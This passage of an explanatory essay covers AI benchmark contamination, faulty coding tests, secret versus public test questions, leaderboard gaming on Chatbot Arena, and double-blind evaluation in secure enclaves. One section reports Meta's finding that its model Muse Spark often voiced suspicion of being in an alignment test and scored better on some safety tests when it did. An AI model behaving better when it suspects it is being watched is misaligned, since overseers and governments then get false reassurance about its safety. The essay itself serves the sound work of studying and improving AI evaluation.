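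Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Like the clean models, the contaminated models now scored practically zero, so they had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. Further training on fresh data reduced the advantage from contamination. Raising the temperature also reduced it, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. Long solutions were more fragile than short ones for the same reason.

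The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to leading models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of those tokens. In a training set of a trillion tokens, the same copies would make up about 0.014%. Larger models memorise more readily, but larger training sets dilute the leaked test, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

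### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many problems in the original SWE-bench had vague task descriptions or unfair tests. It had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and released the best 500 in August 2024. Developers adopted the set as their standard measure of coding ability. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations.

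OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. It reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

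That 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model with no prior knowledge that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit covered problems that a strong model tended to fail, so the error rate among the other 362 is presumably much lower. Even so, the 82 faulty problems alone exceed the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated for the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

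The faulty tests made the contamination worse. A test that rejects valid solutions still accepts the original one, so a model that has memorized the original has an advantage on problems that other models fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests checked for a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not require, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the Django release that introduced the parameter.

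OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns on each problem. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked and might have given hints, so a second model checked for that in the strongest cases. OpenAI published striking examples but did not report how many problems each model remembered.

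In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each task to a model one piece at a time and check whether its answers included details they had not yet given. For every model, over 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and for over 18% the model recalled the fix or the tests themselves.

The researchers also disguised the code. They reworded the task descriptions, changed names throughout (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffled the order of functions, and rewrote the relevant passages without changing what the code did. Four models then scored between 6.0 and 14.4 points lower. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models, although the models needed more steps, so the drop on the older tasks can't be explained by the disguise making the work harder. Some of the lost points may reflect useful knowledge, since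 knowing how Django is laid out helps anyone who works on Django. That knowledge won't help with a company's private code, which is what many readers of the score care about.

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the leaked tasks instead. They tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a repository, a sign that it had trained on that repository, and then whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. On medium-difficulty tasks, removing the suspect ones lowered the success rates of the ten best entries by more than 20% in relative terms, for example from 50% to under 40%. But the loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Newer models seem to depend less on memory, and the formula predicts some of the decline because inflation falls as true ability rises.

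Outsiders can also audit a public test. Anyone can open the Pylint task and see that the test requires a function name the description leaves out. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar fault in widely used public test software from EleutherAI, which had scored MATH's own reference solutions at about 70%. Nobody outside Scale AI can run such checks on DualChem.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated review confirmed faults in 200 tasks, and a team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found faults in 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. OpenAI's models compete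 on both of the benchmarks it audited, but this conflict of interest is less worrying because other people can inspect the same tasks.

Some developers now screen their own results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from the headline scores in its Opus 4.7 release notes. This is better than no screening, but the developer decides what counts as a sign. A common method is to compare the model's solution with the original fix. Wu and colleagues point out that this can flag a model that reached the same fix by reasoning, and miss one that remembered the idea but wrote it differently.

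### When a model recognises the test

Publication can distort a safety test even if the test has no answer key to memorise. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, released in April 2026, Meta used software to search the written reasoning of its model Muse Spark for any suspicion that it was taking part in an alignment test. The average rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal ones, though the report's opening summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%. On DeceptionBench, a public test of lying, the rate was about 36%.

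Meta leaves open whether the model suspected a test more often on public tests because its training data described them or because the internal scenarios looked more realistic. On three tests, the model's results were statistically significantly better when it voiced suspicion. On AbstentionBench, where the right response is to decline to answer, it declined 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% when it didn't. Meta cautions that something else, such as an unusually obvious question, could cause both the suspicion and the good answer. It found no sign of the problem in its tests of dangerous abilities, though a model can also recognise a test without writing so.

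A memorised answer makes a model look more capable than it is, which gives a government a false alarm if the test measures dangerous abilities. Meta saw hints that two rival models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes recalled winning entries to the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, which Meta used to judge whether AI could speed up AI development. A model that behaves better when it recognises a safety test gives a government false reassurance, which is probably the worse mistake.

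### Remedies that keep the questions public

The easiest remedy is a canary string, a long random code that the benchmark's makers put in every file so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training data. The string also helps detect leaks, because a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering on these strings and putting a password on the files, which keeps out crawlers even if the password is public. These measures depend on the developers' cooperation, which outsiders can't check. The string also disappears when someone quotes a question in a blog post or translates it. It could not have protected the Django question, because the answer was already in Django's own code.

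Less trust is needed if the evaluator records when each question first appeared and scores a model only on questions newer than its training data. Chen and colleagues did this by using tasks that appeared after the models' release. However, a month's new questions may be few and cover a narrow range of problems, and each new model makes the existing questions too old to use. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, against about 2 points with 500. Scores from different months also come from different questions, so a rise may only mean that the newer questions were easier.

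Some benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule. LiveBench does so monthly and publishes the questions after use, but Wohnig and colleagues rate it as only partly resistant to contamination and note that it depends on one team's willingness to keep updating it. They propose that evaluators retire a fixed fraction of the questions each round, publish the retired ones for audit, and never use them for scoring again. Retiring a quarter each round would replace every question in four rounds. Because the questions stay secret while they count toward scores, this plan works partly like a held-out test.

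Writing new questions is easier if the benchmark's makers publish their method. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026), a test of repairs to cryptographic software, does this so that others can produce new tasks when the old ones become contaminated, though it acknowledges that no benchmark can fully escape contamination. The disguises of Chen and colleagues could also make existing questions usable for longer. Their software builds each disguise from a random seed, so an evaluator could use a new seed for each test and publish it afterwards, allowing anyone to rebuild the same version. A model that remembers the idea behind a fix would still have an advantage.

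### Can a test be both reproducible and leak-proof?

Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it to a model. They see a fundamental tension between reproducibility and robustness that cannot be fully avoided, and would choose robustness if forced to choose. They would replace fixed benchmarks with procedures that others can repeat using new tasks, which would let others replicate findings but not reproduce the exact results. Most of them worked at Kaggle, which runs the kind of AI competitions they recommend.

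Their rule also covers secret tests, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers has to send the questions there. The developer could log the questions and train on them. Truong and colleagues raise the same worry and contrast it with school exams, where pupils forget most of what they read. But the evaluator keeps the answer key, so the developer would still have to work out the answers, and one logged copy is far fewer than the 100 that mattered in Schaeffer's experiment. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it probably overstates how much one use spoils a test.

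Publishing test questions can inflate the scores only of models trained afterwards, because it can't change a model that has already finished training. If an evaluation body tests an open-weight model and then releases every question, outsiders can rerun the test on the same weights and get an uncontaminated result for as long as they keep a copy. With a model that stays on its developer's servers, this works only until the developer changes or withdraws it. So a rule that made evaluators publish their questions along with each report would make that report easier to check without making its scores less valid. The next round of testing would need new questions, which somebody would have to write, check and pay for.

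## Secret questions with a published design

Writing new questions for every report is expensive, so evaluation bodies want to reuse the ones they have, which requires keeping them secret. Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose that evaluators hide only the benchmark content and publish the full design. Developers then couldn't train on the questions, but outsiders could still judge whether the score measures what the evaluator says it measures.

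Suppose a benchmark measures how well models give legal advice. Its content would be 400 client questions, the reference answers, the rule for marking responses and the formula that turns the marks into a score. Its design would include a definition of good advice, an explanation of how lawyers chose the topics, and a study comparing the scores with the judgement of practising lawyers. Someone who read only the design could object that the test covers just contract law, but could not find a wrong reference answer.

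Scoring doesn't fit clearly into either content or design. Truong and colleagues define the marking rule and the formula as content, which they want hidden, but they also list scoring criteria among the things evaluators should make transparent. Readers need to know how the evaluator marked the answers to understand what a score of 70% means.

### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five tests. One is the SAT, which people take for admission to American universities. The other four test AI systems: NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

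| Test | What it keeps secret | What it publishes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Current questions | Test specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Universities can judge the score without seeing the questions |
| NIST face recognition | Test images, often even after the test has ended | Test protocols, error rates, and analyses of errors by race, age and sex | Companies can't tune their software to the images, but outsiders can't look for mislabelled ones |
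| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and a general description of the method | Readers rely on Scale's word for the quality of the questions |
| Chatbot Arena | Very little, but visitors keep writing new questions | The ranking method, and part of the questions and votes | Memorising old questions is little help, but developers can tune a model to voters' tastes |
| HELM | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items that could identify patients | Questions, model outputs, scoring scripts and known limitations | Anyone can reproduce a score, and any developer can train on the test |

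The SAT and the NIST test come closest to the proposal, but both have advantages that most AI evaluators lack. SAT candidates sit in a supervised room and can't copy the paper. NIST runs companies' face recognition software on its own images, so the images never leave NIST, whereas the questions for a commercial language model usually go to its developer. SAT scores can also be checked against students' later college grades. Evaluators who test whether a model could help with a cyberattack have no comparable record, so even a fully published design may contain little evidence that the test measures the right thing.

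SEAL keeps about as much secret as NIST does, but Scale has a commercial interest in the results because it sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues point out that the training tasks may resemble the test tasks, which could give clients an advantage even if no one leaks a question. Scale excludes models that may already have seen its questions. Truong and colleagues praise its transparent methodology but rate the publicity of its design as only low to moderate, and the rating seems fairer than the praise.

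They probably overstate Chatbot Arena's openness when they say it releases all its questions, answers and votes. The site, now called Arena, says in its *FAQ* that it shares only a portion of its voting data and does not release full conversation logs.

### When hiding the test helps

Truong and colleagues argue for secret content using theories from economics and computer science about how people respond to a rule that rewards performance. The developer responds to whatever test the evaluator sets, so the benefit of hiding part of the test depends on how the developer uses the information it has.

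Braverman and Garg (2020) studied people who can spend resources to change how they appear to a classifier, a program that accepts or rejects them. They measured efficiency as the classifier's accuracy minus the resources people spend on changing their appearance, and showed that the most efficient classifier must be partly random. Suppose a safety test has a pass mark of 70. A developer whose model scores 68 has a strong incentive to gain two more points by any means. If the evaluator draws the questions at random from a large hidden pool, the score varies from one test to the next, and tuning the model to gain two points raises its chance of passing only slightly. The pool has to stay hidden because a developer that knew every question could prepare for all of them.

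Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied hidden weights, meaning how much each part of a test counts towards the final score. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between coding and mathematics. Each unit adds 1.2 points in coding or 1 point in mathematics, but the evaluator doesn't know that the developer is better at coding. The developer has two options worth comparing:

| | Put all effort into coding | Divide effort to score equally in both |
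|---|---|---|
| Evaluator announces that each subject counts for half | 6 points | About 5.5 points |
| Evaluator will toss a coin to pick the one subject that counts | 12 points or 0, averaging 6 | About 5.5 points either way |

With announced weights, the developer ignores mathematics. With the coin toss, a developer that dislikes risk may accept a slightly lower average to avoid the chance of scoring zero. The tester then gets a more balanced model without knowing the developer's strengths. A developer that doesn't mind risk would still choose coding, so the result depends on the developer's risk aversion as well as on what the tester doesn't know.

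Whether to hide a test depends mainly on whether developers would respond to it by gaming it or by improving their models. A pupil who learns that the exam covers quadratic equations might memorise last year's answers or learn to solve quadratic equations. Hiding the test makes the scores more accurate if developers mostly memorise, but leaves them guessing what to fix if they mostly improve their models. The hybrid proposal works best if seeing the questions mostly helps developers game the test, while reading the design mostly helps them improve their models. That is plausible, and the models that memorised MATH problems but failed reworded versions support the first half. Truong and colleagues offer no experiment on the second half.

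Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a rule can make it less accurate when the person setting it doesn't know what participants believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that groups that pool information can infer a hidden rule better than others, giving the groups unequal chances of improving. Likewise, a developer that submits many models to a secret benchmark may learn more about it than a newcomer.

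### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The strongest objection to secret questions is that readers must trust whoever holds them to write correct questions, mark the answers fairly and keep the questions from every developer. Wohnig and colleagues complain that private benchmarks give the curator sole control of access, updates and scoring.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems. It required the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of email and online editors. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The first version of the FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support was released the same day. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to OpenAI's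 support and reported that many of the mathematicians had not known about it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. An independent auditor would therefore have needed consent from OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark ranked. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract let Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically.

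Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since nobody outside could check it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running the test on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score, which its rivals could not do. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was honest. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

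Epoch's account of the holdout set was confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Glazer said that the team was still developing it. Epoch later described an unfinished set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not the independent test Epoch had promised, because OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He was right that the safeguard was weak, since OpenAI could afford to hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems.

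Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. It also got better terms for Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and that Epoch withheld the questions and solutions for the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and 3 of the 28 that it had (11%). If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, the model would probably have done better on those. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out such training, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

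Secrecy also made it harder to find mistakes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which also provides the prompt, the code, a conflict of interest notice and links to 12 public problems. Epoch deserves credit for announcing the errors, but developers and journalists had been comparing models on this test for a year and a half, and nobody without access to the private problems could have known how many were faulty.

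### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer that is allowed to take a test many times and publish only one result can also gain an advantage, even without seeing the questions in advance. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

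Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of 2 million of these contests and found that Arena let some companies test unreleased models under code names and withdraw them without publishing a score. Meta tested 27 such models before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 in early 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they inferred from what the rules allowed that companies kept the best result.

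A score is partly luck because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 if this is the usual 95% margin. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. So a company that entered 27 identical models and published the best score could expect to gain about 20 points from luck.

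Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but the complaint is that a company can publish whichever score came out higher. Arena estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The estimates are compatible, since luck matters less with more votes. Singh and colleagues also simulated companies whose variants differed in quality. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is inconsistent. Arena reasonably objected that the size of the gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked.

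The disagreement is about whether a higher score reflects gaming or improvement. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena says that helping a company find its best version is "a good thing", and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. Singh and colleagues think that companies choose the version that suits Arena's voters, which may not be better at anything else.

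Some evidence supports their view. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developers, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain on the live site could differ.

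The Llama 4 release is more direct evidence. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Both sides had something to gain from the argument. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, as they disclose, and Cohere's models compete on the site. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

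Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including private ones, and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. They also wanted Arena to list the models it removed, remove open and closed models at equal rates, and show visitors under-tested models more often. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of these recommendations. Arena keeps a public list of retired models. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the score if it isn't. If a company tested a model privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

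New votes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it if Arena keeps counting the old ones. An 11-point gain over 3,000 votes would fall to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes. The policy still lets companies test several private variants and withdraw any of them, while tests of public models can't be stopped once they begin. Arena also doesn't tell readers how many variants a company tried, although it could easily publish that number.

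### Sealed tests, audits and retired questions

The PeerBench proposal, which Wohnig and colleagues published in October 2025, tries to make a secret test checkable afterwards. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A monthly round would go like this:

1. Several independent groups, which the proposal calls validators, write secret questions and scoring rules. Each group publishes a hash of its files.
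2. They put the questions to every registered model and publish hashes of the answers.
3. A public source of random numbers picks some of the questions for early release. Other groups check them against the hashes and rerun them.
4. At the end of the round the groups publish all the questions and answers, and never use those questions for scoring again.

Only models released before the groups wrote the questions can take part. Each group pays a deposit, which it loses if the others catch it cheating. A group's reputation affects how much its questions count. Developers have to register before each round and can't withdraw a bad score, which deals with the problem on Chatbot Arena. Retired questions become a public practice set that researchers can use to debug their models.

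The hashes show that a group didn't change its questions or answers after the fact, but not that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them to an AI company. Wohnig and colleagues also call for testing in a sealed environment, but in the prototype the groups query models through servers the developers provide, so the developers could log every question. Replacing the whole test each month would be expensive. Wohnig and colleagues prefer in principle to retire only a fraction of it, but they leave the method to future work, along with a fair way to combine scores from different groups.

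Hashes could also solve the problem of hidden scoring. An evaluation body could publish a hash of its scoring weights before testing and reveal the weights with the results. Developers couldn't tune their models to the weights, and the body couldn't change them after seeing the scores to favour a particular model.

People have to check the quality of the questions. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a board with rotating members from several institutions, and summaries of each test's topics and difficulty. An outside audit need not cover every question. If 42% of the original FrontierMath problems had errors, a random sample of 30 would have contained about 12 or 13 faulty ones, enough to reveal the problem if the auditors were good enough mathematicians to spot them. The sample should be random because a body choosing its own examples could pick those it had checked most carefully. The auditors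 also need the right to see the questions even if a sponsor objects, which Epoch's first contract with OpenAI did not give them.

Some tests don't need secrecy. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes an Epoch benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. There was no answer key to leak, and outsiders can check a proof without trusting Epoch. But this only works where a machine can verify the answer, and once someone publishes a proof, later models can train on it.

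### What a rule would require

A rule based on the proposal of Truong and colleagues, with these repairs added, would give an evaluation body six duties:

1. Publish the benchmark design, including what the test measures, how the authors wrote and checked the questions, and the evidence that the scores mean what the body says they mean.
2. Publish a hash of the questions, answer key and scoring rule before testing any model, and reveal the scoring rule with the results.
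3. Let independent experts inspect a random sample of the questions, and publish the error rate they find.
4. Retire questions on a fixed schedule and publish them with their answers, unless they are too dangerous to release.
5. State who paid for the test, who owns the questions, and which developers have seen the questions or the answers. Contributors should know this before they start work, and readers should find it next to every score.
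6. Report how many versions of a model the developer submitted, and publish the score of each one, including any that the developer withdrew.

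## Testing a secret model on secret questions in a secure enclave

Even with those duties in place, the company under test can still read the questions when they reach its servers. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but then the company has to hand over the weights, which are valuable and could be stolen. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy, since each side has something to keep secret from the other.

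Most evaluators send the company their questions and rely on its promise not to keep them. Companies rarely send evaluators the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a company gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. NIST's new evaluation platform invites companies to submit models for testing on hidden data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, but taking part is voluntary and the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Evaluators can avoid the problem with open-weight models by testing their own copies.

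Trask and colleagues propose running the test inside a secure enclave, whose encrypted hardware hides each side's secret from the other. They call this a double-blind evaluation, and they tried it on a Google model in 2026.

### How a double-blind test runs

Suppose a government institute has 500 secret questions about chemical weapons and wants to put them to a company's model.

1. The company supplies a mock interface, which accepts questions and returns dummy answers in the right format. The institute uses it to write and debug its test software without touching the real model.
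2. One side rents a machine with enclave hardware and starts it. That side can switch the machine off, but gets no other privilege.
3. Both sides ask the chip for a signed statement of the software it is running, and check it before sending anything secret.
4. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the institute uploads its questions and scoring code. The encrypted connections end inside the enclave, so the cloud provider can't read what passes through them.
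5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the result that the two sides agreed on, normally totals rather than individual answers.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, handles the uploads and approvals.

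The code review is difficult because a company's code for running its model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues get around this by using the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are public and harmless. The company may black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The institute can then approve code it can't fully read, and it can hide parts of its own scoring code in the same way.

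Even approved code can leak secrets through its results. A dishonest institute could write scoring code that copies the model's weights into the results, so the size of the results matters. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes and the enclave releases 10 kilobytes, the institute can get at most a six-millionth of them. The company could likewise have its code hide the questions in the model's answers, so it too should receive only totals.

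### How the chip proves which software it runs

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each enclave chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe three mechanisms that use this signature to justify trust in the software.

During measurement, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. A reproducible build compiles source code into exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash, for everyone who runs it. Ordinary builds often produce different files from the same code, for instance because they include the build time in the file. During verification, each side compares the chip's list with the hashes it expects.

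Here is an example with invented codes, much shorter than real ones. The institute has built every layer from the published source code:

| Layer | Hash from the institute's own build | Hash in the chip's signed list |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| PySyft | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Program that starts the test | d350 | 71be |

The codes in the last row don't match. Someone may have added a line that saves each question to a file, or the company may have sent an older version by mistake. The institute doesn't need to know which, because it withholds its questions until the codes agree. Without a reproducible build, it would have nothing to put in the middle column. From the code 71be, it could tell only that the machine was running some fixed program, not what the program did.

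The institute also sends the chip a random number to include in the signed list, so nobody can pass off an old list from when the machine was clean. The list contains an encryption key that the enclave made when it started, which ties the connection to that enclave. An institute without the staff to rebuild the software can ask someone else to do it. Every honest rebuild gives the same codes, so one person can expose a swap by publishing a mismatch.

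For this to work, all the code above the chip's firmware must be open source, or at least code that the checking program can vet. The firmware is closed, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer's chip runs the same firmware, which makes it hard for a cloud provider to use the firmware against a single customer.

### The pilots

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. The trial ran GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. Neither side had a secret to protect, so the trial tested little beyond the software. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that uploading and running everything took 1 minute 11 seconds.

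In the 2026 pilots both sides did have secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, and ran it on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that opened in January 2026, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI used them to try to get help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

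Trask and colleagues give no sample size or score for either run. AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers itself, then sent Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. So the pilots show that two organisations can complete such a test, but the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

The pilots also didn't measure how much computing time the enclave adds. *Double Blind Evals* puts it at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about its own chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, though McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. The enclave slowed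 ordinary use by about 7%, but by 33% when a tool was also reading the model's internal calculations.

The difference arises because encryption slows the link between the machine's main processor and its AI chips, while the chips themselves run at nearly full speed. Software for running models normally records a sequence of instructions and replays it with a single command, so there is little traffic to encrypt. The tool for reading the model's internals can't work with a recording, so the processor has to send every instruction separately, which is slow even without encryption. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use without an enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and the enclave. An evaluator reading the model's internals in an enclave would therefore wait nearly five times as long, mostly because of the tool.

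This matters because some evaluators want more than a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), for example, argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. For ordinary questions, though, computing time is a minor expense. Trask and colleagues say most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which is plausible, but they report no hours or costs.

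### What the evaluator still has to trust

Google says in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper qualifies this claim. Google could not rewrite its model to use only open source operations, so part of the model's code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. The operating system for Google's enclave has public source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because each one includes a private signing key. Google's own service also signed and checked the statement about which software was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

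So the pilot departed from the method at the points that protect the evaluator from the company. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can't break an enclave without colluding with the chip maker, but this seems too strong. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers, warns that enclaves usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In the pilot, Google ran the data centre, so it had physical access to the machine, and it also had the most to gain from seeing the questions.

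Still, AVERI was probably much better off than with the ordinary interface. Questions most often leak through carelessness, when a log ends up in a training set, and Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to get these. But the guarantee against deliberate cheating is weaker than the announcement suggests.

The obvious fix is to use a cloud that neither side owns and to verify the software without the cloud provider's help. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, which runs models in enclaves and publishes a policy listing the approved model and software versions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But using it would put Google's weights on a competitor's machines, and Google may be as uneasy about that as AVERI should be about using Google's. A government data centre might suit both, if Google trusts the government.

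Running the same test on Intel and AMD hardware makes a matching score more credible, because an attacker would have had to tamper with both, but it also exposes the questions to two machines that could leak them. An evaluator can look for leaks without trusting any hardware by running a random half of its questions and holding back the rest. When the company releases its next model, the evaluator tests it on both halves, and a better score on the used half suggests a leak. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points, so this method would catch only a leak that raised scores substantially.

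The size of the model is a temporary problem. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must take up less than that, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights alone would fill 25 such chips. Pour Demain's eight-chip test shows that enclaves can already handle large models, but no one's secrets were at stake in it. Trask and colleagues plan to try linking many machines with encrypted connections.

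Total scores also leave out errors that transcripts reveal. AVERI avoided this by having the answers sent to it, but nobody else can check its grading. It could let a second evaluator regrade the answers under the same confidentiality terms, or publish a hash of them so that a later audit could detect any changes. Tests of AI agents would be harder to run this way because agents often need the internet and the enclave blocks outgoing messages, so the whole simulated network would have to fit inside the enclave.

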